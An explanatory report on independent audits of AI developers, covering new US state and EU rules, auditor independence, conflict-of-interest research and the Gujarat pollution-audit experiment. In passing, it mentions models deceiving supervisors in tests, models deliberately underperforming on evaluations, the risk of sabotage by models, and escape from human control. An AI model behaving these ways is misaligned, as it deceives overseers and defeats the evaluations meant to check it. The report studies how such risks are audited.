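# Independent Evaluation Panels for AI Audits: Independence, Fixed Terms and the Right to Publish Unedited Findings

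## What an outside audit of an AI developer is and who conducts one

An audit of an AI developer, the company that builds an AI model, is an examination by an outside party against stated criteria. It may cover the model, the company's safety practices, or both, and it ends in a conclusion that other people can rely on. Until recently, developers could choose whether to allow outside examination, but that began to change in 2026. In July, Illinois became the first US state to require yearly audits of the largest developers. In August, the European Commission gained the power to send independent experts to test general-purpose models on the EU market, and in September, California enacted two laws about auditors.

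An audit differs from an evaluation, although people often use the two words interchangeably. An evaluation measures what a model can do or tends to do. A tester might ask a model a thousand virology questions and count the right answers, or place it in a simulated office and watch whether it deceives its supervisor. An audit must reach a judgement about whether the company's claim is true or its conduct meets the standard. The auditor may run evaluations to reach that judgement, but some audits need none. To find out whether a developer has secured its model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model, which a thief could copy), an auditor would read access logs and interview security staff, and might not need to test the model at all.

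*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "evaluation" for any measurement of models or organisations, "verification" for confirming a specific claim, and "assessment" for either or both. It defines an audit as a combination of evaluation and verification that relies on deep access to non-public information. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) uses the terms more loosely, treating assessing, evaluating, auditing and verifying as closely related versions of one activity. The distinction matters in practice because a developer that reports an "external evaluation" may mean that a few contractors spent a week using the public chatbot, and a hurried reader will assume the developer was audited.

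Evaluations can also be unreliable, which weakens any audit that relies on them. The Center for Democracy and Technology points out that it is still notoriously hard to build tests that reliably measure what the testers want to know. A low score on a test of weapons knowledge could mean that the model lacks the knowledge, that the testers questioned it badly, or that it performed below its ability.

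### The three parties

Every audit involves a developer, an auditor and the people who rely on the result: customers, investors, insurers, regulators, and members of the public who are affected by it but will never read the report. Brundage and colleagues describe the problem that audits address. The developer has the evidence but also has a reason to present it favorably, while outsiders, who have no such reason, usually cannot see enough to judge. An auditor is supposed to see what the developer sees and have no more stake in the conclusion than an outsider does.

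Developers don't publish everything and let people judge for themselves, because some of the information is dangerous, such as the details of how a model might help someone make a chemical weapon, and some of it is a trade secret. Much of it also means little to anyone but a specialist. The people who rely on an audit therefore have to take the auditor's word for things they cannot check. This makes an audit harder to trust than an ordinary product test, which a doubter can repeat by buying the same toaster.

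Developers have their own reasons to want audits. A careless company can make the same safety claims as a careful one while spending less on safety. Brundage and colleagues argue that credible audits would let the careful company show customers the difference. This is plausible, but developers who want to impress customers have as much reason to buy favourable audits as rigorous ones.

The people relying on an audit's result also need different amounts of certainty. A government deciding whether a rival's developer has kept a promise needs more than a business choosing between two chatbots. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four "AI Assurance Levels". At the lowest, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about the properties of a particular system. At the highest, the auditor has checked enough directly to rule out material deception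 by the company. When they wrote, they considered the lowest level the best that existing audits achieved and the top two not yet feasible.

### The kinds of audit body

The most familiar kind of audit body is a commercial firm that the developer hires, much as companies hire accountants to check their books. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, hired Schellman, a US compliance auditor. By January 2025, Schellman had certified that Anthropic's procedures met ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI. Such an audit assesses the company's management system, so readers can learn little from the certificate about what Claude can do.

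Non-profit evaluators came to auditing from research. METR, a group that tests how well AI models carry out long tasks on their own, reviewed a report in which Anthropic assessed the risk of sabotage by its own models. Brundage and colleagues count that review among the first audits to reach their lowest assurance level. An audit can go beyond running tests, as this one did when METR examined the company's reasoning about risk.

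Governments have also set up institutes. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation both test models before release. According to Brundage and colleagues, this testing revealed safety problems that developers fixed before releasing their models.

A public authority can also appoint a panel, meaning a group of named individuals who serve for a set term. Article 68 of the EU's AI Act provides for a scientific panel of independent experts, whom the European Commission selects for their knowledge of general-purpose AI models. The panel mainly advises the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises those models, and alerts it to serious risks. The Commission may also appoint panel members to conduct evaluations.

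Whether private bodies or governments should do most of the auditing is still debated. Brundage and colleagues want private bodies to conduct audits and governments to set the rules and supervise the auditors. They argue that governments struggle to hire enough specialists and keep up with the technology, and that letting the state both regulate and audit developers would concentrate a lot of power. The concern about power seems stronger than the one about expertise. By their own account, government institutes were among the few outsiders who had tried out deeper access to models by the end of 2025, which counts against the view that the state is least equipped for the job. Several of the authors also work for organisations that conduct assessments, including METR, so they have an interest in a private market.

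### Outside assessment at the end of 2025

The same paper reports that frontier AI auditing, as it defines the term, did not yet exist in December 2025 ("frontier" means models no more than a year behind the best). There was only a patchwork of voluntary assessments, concentrated among a few developers. Most evaluators had the same access as ordinary users. They could send the model a prompt and read its response, but they could not see its internal workings or the company's documents. A few got early or privileged access.

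Developers and evaluators typically signed a new confidential contract for each job, which neither regulators nor the public could usually read. Developers could substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that used non-public information. Some companies mentioned outside evaluators without naming them in their system cards, the documents that developers publish alongside new models, so outsiders would not have known whom to ask about what the evaluators had been able to test.

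Brundage and colleagues also found that the assessments were narrow and soon out of date. Most examined what a model could do and, increasingly, tendencies such as deception, but few examined how the company made its safety decisions. Most also covered a system at only one point in time. Developers often updated their systems without giving outsiders access to reassess them, so a sound finding from March might no longer apply in June. Evaluators also depended on developers' goodwill for access and sometimes for funding, which they could lose by reporting a harsh finding.

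### The American state laws

The law that goes furthest is the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which requires "large frontier developers" to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance. These are companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the audit requirement starts on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first meets that description, whichever is later. A company that skips the audit faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for later violations. For the smallest company covered, the first penalty is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue.

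Sources differ on when Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill. Latham & Watkins' law firm alert, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), gives the date as July 7. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) gives July 6, as does *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* by Dougherty (2026), who photographed the ceremony. July 6 is very likely right, because it was a Monday, and the sponsor's announcement, Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*, says the bill was signed on a Monday. Sources also disagree about whether New York's 2025 law on frontier models requires an audit. Dougherty says it requires a single audit when a company first becomes large enough, while both law firms find no audit requirement in it.

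The Illinois audit is narrower than a general safety review. The auditor reports on whether a large developer has substantially complied with the Act's rules and assesses its internal controls. The rules require each large developer to publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", which sets out how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. The Act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime committed by a model without meaningful human supervision, or a model's escape from human control.

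Critics have raised two objections to this design. Scott Wisor of Secure AI, an advocate who helped shape the bill, told Dougherty that a company could carry out every step it promised, pass its audit, and still release something dangerous. TechNet, a technology industry group, objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards to guide them. Words like "substantially complied" do leave a lot to judgement, but standards can develop with practice. Wisor's objection is more serious, because the Act lists the topics that a framework must address but lets the company choose the thresholds at which a model counts as dangerous. The developer therefore sets much of the standard it is audited against.

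The computing threshold could also exclude important models. Brundage and colleagues define the frontier by what models can do, because they consider capabilities more directly related to risk than computing power. Under the Illinois definition, a model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations is not a frontier model, even if it is very capable.

California, by contrast, has two laws that regulate auditors but do not require developers to hire one. Governor Gavin Newsom approved SB 813 on September 9, 2026 (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). It gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028 to work out how it will designate "independent verification organizations", meaning auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. Companies, non-profits and academic institutions can all apply. The law expressly allows developers to operate without such an audit, and *Newsom Signs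 McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, describes the framework as voluntary. Developers do get some benefit from volunteering, because if someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed the recognised standards is relevant evidence, though it does not settle the case.

The companion law, AB 1405, is stricter. It became law the same day and bars anyone from offering, selling or conducting a "covered AI audit" from January 1, 2029 without registering with the state (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). The term includes audits of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. On a plain reading, it would not apply to a research group that only measures a model's hacking skill.

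Virginia has so far ordered only a study. Its governor approved HB 797 on April 8, 2026, and FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence; framework for person/entity acting as an independent verification org* (2026) lists July 1 as its effective date. The act, published in the Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (2026), directs a legislative commission on technology to consider whether the state should build a framework for independent verification organisations. A second act, the General Assembly's *Chapter 426*, orders the same study and sets a deadline of November 1, 2026 for the commission's report. The Transparency Coalition, a campaign group, expects legislators to take up a licensing bill in early 2027 if all goes to plan (*These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*).

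### The European Union and the US Congress

The EU's AI Act allows the authorities to examine models, whereas Illinois requires developers to hire an examiner. Under Article 92, the AI Office may evaluate a general-purpose model if the developer's documents leave it unclear whether the developer is complying with the Act, or if the office wants to investigate a systemic risk, especially after an alert from the scientific panel. The Commission may appoint independent experts, from the panel or elsewhere, to carry out the evaluation. Article 68, on the panel, has applied since August 2, 2025, and Article 92 since August 2, 2026. Article 92 does not require the office to examine any particular model, so a developer could go for years without an evaluation.

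Congress has passed no comparable law. The bill closest to the Illinois model is the FRONTIER Act (Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting). Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on July 23, 2026 with four cosponsors, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* reported that the bill, as introduced, would require large frontier developers to undergo independent audits and publish transparency reports. Supporters include Fathom, an organisation that promotes private verification of AI. In a statement on Capitol Releases, its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, called for "a competitive market of independent verifiers".

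The bill grew out of a longer discussion draft, the Great American AI Act. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that the draft would have overridden state laws on the development of AI models for three years. That could have stopped the Illinois audits before they began. Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), in the newsletter Transformer, reports that neither the act nor its two main rivals had become law by December 4, 2026. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a developer releases an advanced model, and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. None of the three would displace stronger state laws. Illinois already lets a developer follow federal rules instead of the state's if the state emergency management agency has designated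 them as equivalent. To be equivalent, the federal rules must include an independent audit.

The credibility of an audit under these rules depends on the safeguards around the auditor. These cover who appoints and pays the audit body, which ties to the developer are prohibited, how long members serve, who can remove them, and what access the developer cannot withdraw. They also cover whether the body can publish without the developer's consent, what the developer may redact or respond to, how soon the findings appear, and who checks the auditor.

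## What independence means and how an auditor loses it

All of these safeguards protect the auditor's independence. The international code of ethics for accountants, published by the International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA, 2024), distinguishes independence of mind from independence in appearance. An auditor has independence of mind, or independence in fact, when they reach a conclusion free of influences that compromise professional judgement. Independence in appearance requires the auditor to avoid circumstances that would probably lead a reasonable and informed third party to conclude that the auditor's integrity, objectivity or scepticism had been compromised.

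Independence in fact and independence in appearance can each exist without the other. Suppose a virologist owns $50,000 of shares in an AI developer. She tests whether its model would help someone make a biological weapon, finds the safeguards weak and reports everything. She is independent in fact but not in appearance, and if she had found the safeguards strong, people would have had little reason to believe her. Her colleague has no shares in the company, no contract with it and no relatives there. But he admires its founders, and when the staff give him a thin explanation for a failed test, he accepts it. He looks independent to an outsider, but his report misleads people.

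The "informed third party" in the code is a hypothetical person who need not be an accountant but knows enough to judge the matter, and who weighs all the facts that the auditor knows or should know. A secret payment therefore damages independence in appearance even if nobody ever discovers it. Uninformed outcry does not damage it. For example, people online may complain if a developer gives an evaluator free use of a model solely to run the tests, but a third party who knew the terms might not object.

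Rules on independence deal mostly with appearance, because regulators can check contracts and share registers but not an auditor's state of mind. *Exploring the IESBA Code*, a guide from the International Federation of Accountants (IFAC), adds that independence of mind is not enough, since people who rely on the report also need confidence in it. Such rules are weak because the admiring colleague would comply with all of them.

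A developer's own staff do not appear independent when they audit its systems, however honest they are. *Independent Evaluations* (2024), by NTIA, a US government agency that advises on technology policy, warns that organisations may judge themselves less strictly than outsiders would. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) reports that outsiders do not regard internal audits as credible or independent, partly because companies rarely share the results.

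### Independent of whom

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free from "commercial or political influence", which includes influence from parties other than the developer being audited. An auditor that earns most of its income from one developer has a motive to be hard on that developer's rivals, so a harsh report does not prove that the auditor is independent.

Evaluators who refuse developers' money need other funding. According to Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI*, philanthropy has helped fill the gap but is unpredictable and too small to support the field. A foundation set up to warn about AI might also prefer alarming results, which could sway an evaluator hoping for another grant. The same article proposes that frontier developers pay into a common fund. That would make it harder for one company to punish an evaluator, but the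 evaluator would still depend on the industry as a whole.

Government evaluators don't need the developer's fees, but they answer to people with interests of their own. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, links institutes and other bodies from nine countries and the European Union. It has refocused on the science of evaluation and describes its purpose as helping to "build trust and support confident adoption". A government that wants people to adopt AI has a stake in reassuring results, so an institute's staff can be entirely independent of developers and still fear their own minister. This is not evidence that any government has softened a finding.

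Dependence on the developer is usually the most serious problem, because the developer has the most to lose from a bad finding and the most ways to punish the auditor for it.

### The five threats

IESBA groups threats to an auditor's independence into five categories. A self-interest threat arises when a financial or other interest could improperly influence the auditor. An AI evaluation company that gets 70% of its revenue from one developer faces this threat, as does a tester who owns shares in the developer.

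A self-review threat arises when auditors have to judge their own earlier work, or a colleague's, and may not evaluate it properly. Suppose a consultancy helps a developer design its controls against model theft and returns a year later to audit them. If it reports that the controls are bad, it is also reporting that its own advice was bad. IFAC gives a similar example, in which an accounting firm audits a client whose expansion the firm's advisory arm helped to plan.

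An auditor who promotes a client's position so far that objectivity suffers creates an advocacy threat. For instance, an evaluator might testify for a developer in a lawsuit over a harmful chatbot, swearing that its safeguards work, and then audit those safeguards. Reporting that they don't work would contradict the evaluator's own testimony.

Familiarity can weaken independence when a long or close relationship makes an auditor too sympathetic to a client or too accepting of its work. The lead auditor may have shared an office with the developer's head of safety for three years, or may have audited the same team so often that they no longer question its explanations enough. Rotating auditors is the usual remedy for the second problem.

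The last threat, intimidation, includes both actual and perceived pressure. IFAC gives the example of a chief executive who threatens to fire the auditors if they take extra time to examine overseas transactions. A developer could apply pressure more subtly by mentioning, during discussion of a draft report, that it hasn't yet decided which evaluators will get early access to its next model.

One circumstance can create several threats. A dominant client, for example, creates both self-interest and intimidation threats. An auditor who faces a threat has not yet lost independence, but under the code must remove the circumstance, reduce the threat to an acceptable level or turn down the work. IFAC explains that review by a knowledgeable and impartial outsider is a common safeguard, but no safeguard is enough when an auditor has a financial interest in the client, so the standards prohibit such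 interests.

Under this system, auditors largely assess the threats to their own independence, so an auditor whose judgement is compromised must use that same judgement to notice the problem. The code warns about unconscious bias and suggests training and consulting others, but these are mild remedies if the bias is strong.

### The auditor's calculation

Economists have usually started from a simpler picture, in which the auditor knows what the honest report would be and works out whether it pays. The standard source is DeAngelo (1981), in *Auditor size and audit quality*. A continuing client is worth something to an auditor beyond the cost of serving it, and a client who can take that profit away has bargaining power. Against this, an auditor who hides a problem to please one client risks losing the others if the truth comes out. In its simplest form, the argument is that a calculating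 auditor reports a bad finding when

**p × L > Q**

Here p is the chance that someone exposes the auditor for hiding the finding, L is what the auditor would then lose, and Q is the future profit that the developer can withdraw in retaliation for an honest report.

Suppose the auditor expects $2 million in profit from renewals of the audit contract and $1 million from consulting for the same developer, so Q is $3 million. If the chance of exposure is 12% and exposure would cost $20 million, the expected loss from hiding the finding is 0.12 × $20 million, or $2.4 million. That is less than Q, so the calculating auditor keeps quiet and is $0.6 million better off on average. The auditor would start reporting if the chance of exposure rose above 15%, or if the cost of exposure rose above $25 million.

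Most of the proposed safeguards change one of these terms. The table applies each safeguard separately to the example. The 50%, 20% and $30 million figures are invented to show the direction of the effect.

| Safeguard | Term it changes | Effect in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on consulting for the developer | Q | Falls from $3m to $2m, below the $2.4m expected loss |
| Single, non-renewable term | Q | Falls to $1m, the consulting profit |
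| A third party appoints and pays the auditor | Q | Falls to $1m, because the developer no longer controls renewal |
| Guaranteed access and removal only for cause | The chance that the developer can retaliate | At 50%, the expected cost of honesty is $1.5m |
| Publication of findings and methods, or inspection of the auditor's files | p | At 20%, the expected loss from hiding rises to $4m |
| Fines, legal liability or loss of a licence | L | At $30m, the expected loss from hiding rises to $3.6m |

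Each safeguard is enough alone in this example only because the amounts on the two sides were close to begin with. If consulting were worth $5 million instead of $1 million, an auditor on a non-renewable term would still have $5 million to lose and would keep quiet. Banning consulting would then do more to protect independence than any limit on the term.

The basic inequality also assumes that the developer is certain to retaliate, but it might not, since replacing an auditor takes time and looks suspicious. If retaliation would lose the auditor $3 million and hiding the finding carries an expected loss of $2.4 million, the auditor gains financially from hiding it only if the chance of retaliation is above 80%. Developers can therefore benefit from seeming vindictive, even if they never retaliate.

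The calculation starts only once the auditor has found a problem and recognised it as one. An auditor who never looked in the right place, or who sincerely thought a serious problem was minor, has nothing to hide.

### Bias that the auditor does not notice

Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) argue in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* that sincere misjudgement of this kind is common. They call the process "moral seduction" and use it to explain why professionals are often unaware of how far conflicts of interest have compromised them.

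*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) reports the most direct test on working auditors. The researchers recruited 139 auditors from one of the four largest accounting firms in the US, nine of whom later withdrew their answers. Each read five cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. The researchers told half the auditors that the company had hired them as its external auditor, and the other half that they were working for an outside investor. Those working for the company approved its accounting 29% of the time, against 21% for those working for the investor. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about 4% of the time.

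Eight percentage points is a modest difference, and when the auditors valued the disputed items themselves, the gap between the groups was not statistically significant. But the manipulation was very weak. There was no real client, fee or relationship, only a sentence or two about who had hired the auditors. They also had reason to be on their guard, because the consent form had "Auditor independence and bias" in its title and they had all recently come from Arthur Andersen, which had just collapsed.

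This first experiment can't show that the bias was unconscious, because the auditors might have knowingly given the answer that suited their role. The second experiment addressed that possibility. The researchers put 112 members of the public into groups of four, made up of a buyer, a seller and an agent for each, and gave everyone the same information about a company for sale. After advising their clients, the agents wrote a private valuation that only the experimenters would see. They earned a $3 bonus if it came within $3 million of an expert panel's figure of $14 million.

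The sellers' agents privately valued the company at $17.6 million on average and the buyers' agents valued it at $9.8 million, even though bias could now only cost them money. They knew their roles had affected them, but not by how much. Buyers' agents thought their valuations were about $0.13 million too low, when they were $4.2 million below the experts'. Sellers' agents also underestimated their bias.

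Some agents received a flat $9, some shared in their client's gains and some hoped for further business from the client. These arrangements made no significant difference to the private valuations, but with 56 agents in six conditions, or about nine in each, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect of money. The bias among agents on a flat fee is more telling, since they gained nothing from it. In a third experiment every agent got a flat fee, and the gap remained, at $16.5 million against $11.3 million. The gap did not differ significantly between agents who had chatted with their clients and those who had never met them.

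Moore and colleagues consider another explanation, that the agents merely wanted their private figures to match the advice they had already given. That may be part of it, but auditors also commit themselves in meetings and draft reports, so the same pull would affect them. A bigger limitation is that nobody in these experiments risked punishment for fraud. The researchers argue, plausibly but without testing it, that the pressures towards bias are immediate and certain, while punishment is distant and unlikely.

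If they are right, the terms of the inequality are not interchangeable. A larger fine or a higher chance of exposure deters auditors who know they are hiding something. It has much less effect on auditors who believe their own lenient conclusion, because they don't think there is anything to expose. Removing the tie to the developer works on both groups. Removing only the profit may not be enough if the auditor still works for the developer, since agents on a flat fee still leaned towards their clients. AI audits leave plenty of room for this kind of bias because the questions are at least as unclear as those in the five accounting cases. For example, the judgement of whether a developer has "substantially complied" with the Illinois Act could depend on who the auditor works for.

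### Disclosing the conflict

The easiest response to a conflict of interest is to disclose it and let readers make allowances. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, found that this can make matters worse. Cain's dissertation of the same title describes the experiment. The experiment divided 147 students into "estimators", who guessed the value of six jars of coins and earned more for accuracy, and "advisors", who could examine the jars closely and suggest a value. The estimators saw each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away, so they needed the advice.

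In one group, the advisors also earned more when the estimators were accurate. In the other two groups, they earned more when the estimators guessed too high, and only one of these groups disclosed this on the advice form. The jars held $18.16 on average. The advisors suggested $16.48 with no conflict, $20.16 with an undisclosed conflict and $24.16 with a disclosed one. After each suggestion, they gave their own best estimate, with a bonus for accuracy. Their suggestions exceeded their own estimates by $3.32 when the conflict was undisclosed and by $7.10 when it was disclosed.

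The estimators did not allow enough for this. Their average error rose from $5.14 without disclosure to $6.69 with it, and their earnings fell from $1.59 to $1.25 a round, though the fall in earnings was just short of statistical significance. Cain offers two reasons for the extra exaggeration: advisors may expect people to discount their advice, and they may feel freer to mislead someone who has been warned.

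A flaw in the coin-jar experiment was that people tended to undervalue the jars even without a conflict, so inflated advice could land closer to the truth, and a sensible estimator who discounted it could end up further away. A follow-up with 261 people used the sale prices of real houses, which the advisors could judge quite well, and kept each advisor with the same estimator for four rounds. The average suggestion was about $204,500 with no conflict, $236,137 with an undisclosed conflict and $255,394 with a disclosed one. *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) reports that estimators again earned less when they knew about the conflict.

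Disclosure can also put pressure on the person receiving it. In another experiment that Loewenstein and colleagues describe, conflicted advisors recommended the worse of two prize draws. 52% of people followed this advice when the conflict was not disclosed, and 81% did when it was. Disclosure made people trust the advice less, but they apparently followed it because refusing would have implied that the advisor was corrupt. The effect was much weaker when an outside source disclosed the conflict privately. This pressure should matter little to most readers of an AI audit, who never meet the auditor, but it could matter more to a regulator who deals with the same audit firm every month.

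The evidence from outside the laboratory is less discouraging. *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, a later study of the same problem, cites research on laws that made drug companies disclose payments to doctors. A Massachusetts law reduced prescriptions of several kinds of drug, both branded and generic. A federal law had little effect on the average payment, but fewer doctors received money and those who did received more. Disclosure may work mainly by making people embarrassed to have conflicts of interest, and much less by helping readers correct for them. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have to disclose their financial relationships, which seems sensible on that basis. Disclosure would also help a regulator enforce a ban, though it would be a poor substitute for one.

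### Whether reputation is enough

Some economists think that most of this worry is misplaced, because an auditor's main asset is a reputation for honesty. DeAngelo draws this conclusion from the same inequality. An auditor caught cheating for one client forfeits the profits it earns from all the others, so those profits act as a kind of bond. Large firms have more to forfeit, so they should be more independent, other things being equal. Arruñada (2000), in *Audit Quality*, builds a wider theory on this point, treating income spread over many clients as the key private incentive for good auditing. He wants regulation to support market forces.

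*Does Size Matter?* (2000) found evidence that auditors are stricter with larger clients, although dependence on fees should make them more lenient. Among companies in possible financial trouble, larger clients were more likely to get a "going concern" report, which warns that the company may not survive. In a broader sample, larger clients also had smaller accruals, the accounting entries that give managers the most room to adjust profits. The study attributes both results to auditors protecting their reputations. In 2000, the US Securities and Exchange Commission tried to separate auditing from most consulting and failed. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, it failed mainly because it lacked evidence that consulting compromised auditors.

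Reputation does restrain financial auditors, though it did not stop Arthur Andersen, a huge firm with many other clients, from approving Enron's false accounts. More importantly, there are good reasons to doubt that the conditions that make reputation work would hold for AI.

One of those conditions is a broad client base. In the worked example, the $20 million loss could represent ten other clients worth $2 million each. An auditor of frontier AI developers might have only two others, because so few such companies exist. Its loss would then be $4 million, and with $3 million at stake, the chance of exposure would have to be above 75% for honesty to be more profitable. A big accounting firm that also audited AI would have more to lose if exposed, which is a reason to let such firms audit AI developers, provided they can find people who understand the models.

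An AI auditor's mistakes are also less likely to be exposed than a financial auditor's. If a company goes bankrupt six months after a clean financial audit, everyone can see that something went wrong. But an auditor who wrongly accepts that a model's safeguards would stop a bioterrorist may never be found out, because a bioterrorist may never try to get past them. The evidence that would reveal the mistake is often confidential, and the developer has usually updated the model by the time anyone asks.

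The reputation theory also assumes that clients want an auditor whom outsiders trust. But a developer that hires an auditor only because the law requires it may prefer a lenient one, in which case a reputation for leniency would bring in business. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat had been free to hire pollution auditors with a reputation for honesty, yet auditors reported more truthfully in a field experiment that, among other changes, stopped factories from choosing and paying them.

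## Who appoints and pays the auditor

A developer that hires its own auditor chooses who does the audit, negotiates the fee, pays it, and can end the engagement, either by dismissing the auditor or by hiring someone else the next year. Most of the developer's influence comes from choosing the auditor, negotiating the fee and being able to end the engagement. Paying the fee does little harm on its own, but people often fail to separate it from the other three powers when they object that an auditor paid by the developer can't be independent.

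Suppose a law makes a developer pay $2 million a year for an audit. A public agency picks the auditor, fixes the fee before the work starts and decides whether to reappoint the auditor. The auditor gets the same $2 million whether the report is favorable or critical. The developer supplies all the money but can't withdraw any of the auditor's future profit, so that term in DeAngelo's inequality is zero. Charging developers also seems fair, since they create the risk and can afford to have it checked.

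Any one of three powers lets a developer influence its auditor. If the developer chooses the auditor, it can pick a lenient one and won't need to bribe or threaten it. If it sets the fee, it can set it so low that the auditor has to skip the expensive tests, or so high that the auditor will do a lot to keep the job. If it can end the engagement, it can put pressure on the auditor by threatening to do so.

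### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on what happens when companies lose the power to appoint and pay their auditors comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year field experiment there with the state's pollution regulator, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

Since 1996, Gujarat had required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant in the study had to hire a certified private firm, which visited three times a year, measured the pollution and sent its report to the plant and the regulator. The safeguards were strict on paper. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could lose them for inaccurate reports, and could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

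In practice, the regulator, the auditors and the plants all agreed that the reports were unreliable. Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees (about $200 to $300). Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, but a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common type in the study, cost roughly 40,000. Some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

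The experiment covered all 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat that were eligible for these audits. The researchers randomly put 233 of them under a new system for 2009 and 2010, while the other 240 kept hiring their own auditors. Under the new system, each plant had to use an auditor the researchers assigned at random. The auditor was paid a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the measurements and leave a small profit.

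Engineering colleges that did not compete for these audits then repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings. The auditors knew about these "back-checks" but not which plants would get one. The typical back-check came ten days after the audit visit. In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

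Towards the end of the second year, the researchers sent the same colleges, unannounced, to a sample of plants under the old system. Auditors hired by the plants had reported 93% of these plants as within the legal limit for airborne particles, but the back-checks found that 59% were over it. The auditors had reported 73% of their readings as between 75% and 100% of the limit, while only 19% of the back-check readings fell in that range. An auditor inventing a reading would probably choose one in that range, because it passes without looking suspiciously good.

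Across all pollutants, 29% of readings under the old system falsely showed a plant as compliant. The new system cut that share by about 80%, but there were still too many particle readings just under the limit.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, which helps rule out the possibility that the new system simply attracted more honest firms. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new system. The researchers had much less data for comparing these firms' readings with the back-checks. That comparison also showed an improvement, but it was not statistically significant.

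Plants under the new system also polluted less. A separate survey about six months after the last audit visits found that their pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average than that of plants under the old system, or about a fifth of the usual spread between readings. Water pollution was 0.30 standard deviations lower, while air pollution showed no clear change. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of the difference. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the overall reduction shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, though they had good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

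The dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from an honest report, made almost all of the reductions, so the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. When the regulator's own inspectors found pollution above ten times the limit, the regulator issued a closure notice or ordered the plant's power cut off more than 70% of the time. It did so less than 10% of the time when pollution was just over the limit. Plants seem to have cleaned up because the regulator would act on the audit, so an honest AI audit may not change much if no regulator acts on it.

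### What the experiment leaves open

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. They had too few plants to test the changes separately, and they expected them to depend on each other. A fixed fee from a central pool would not stop a plant from choosing a lenient auditor if it could still pick its own. Back-checks would be a weak incentive if a reputation for leniency still brought in work. Random assignment would not help much if the fee didn't cover the cost of taking measurements.

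The evidence on the separate parts of the reform doesn't come from random assignment. When auditors began to receive bonuses for accuracy in the second year, reported pollution at plants under the new system rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to plants under the old system, which suggests that the bonus itself improved reporting. There was also tentative evidence that back-checks mattered. Audit firms that had recently had a client back-checked began to report more accurately at plants under the old system, where they had not expected checks. The Gujarat results therefore don't prove that changing who appoints the auditor is enough.

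The experiment also did not test a fund that the audited companies pay for, since the researchers raised the money for the central pool themselves. It shows that auditors can report more honestly when the company they audit isn't their customer, but not what happens when the companies finance the pool and start asking for a say in how it works.

Two years may also be too short to see how plants would get around the new system. Duflo and colleagues mention that the back-checkers might eventually collude with the auditors. Pollution is also easier to check than most of what an AI auditor examines. A second team can repeat a dust measurement within a fortnight, and it could repeat a test of a model's hacking skill if the developer kept the same version available. But two honest auditors could read the same documents and disagree about whether a company's safety procedures were adequate.

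Gujarat kept part of the reform. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports that the regulator issued new guidelines in 2015 requiring random assignment. The four researchers belong to J-PAL, a research network, but 3ie, which funds evaluations of development programmes and supported the study, also reports that the revised scheme cited the findings.

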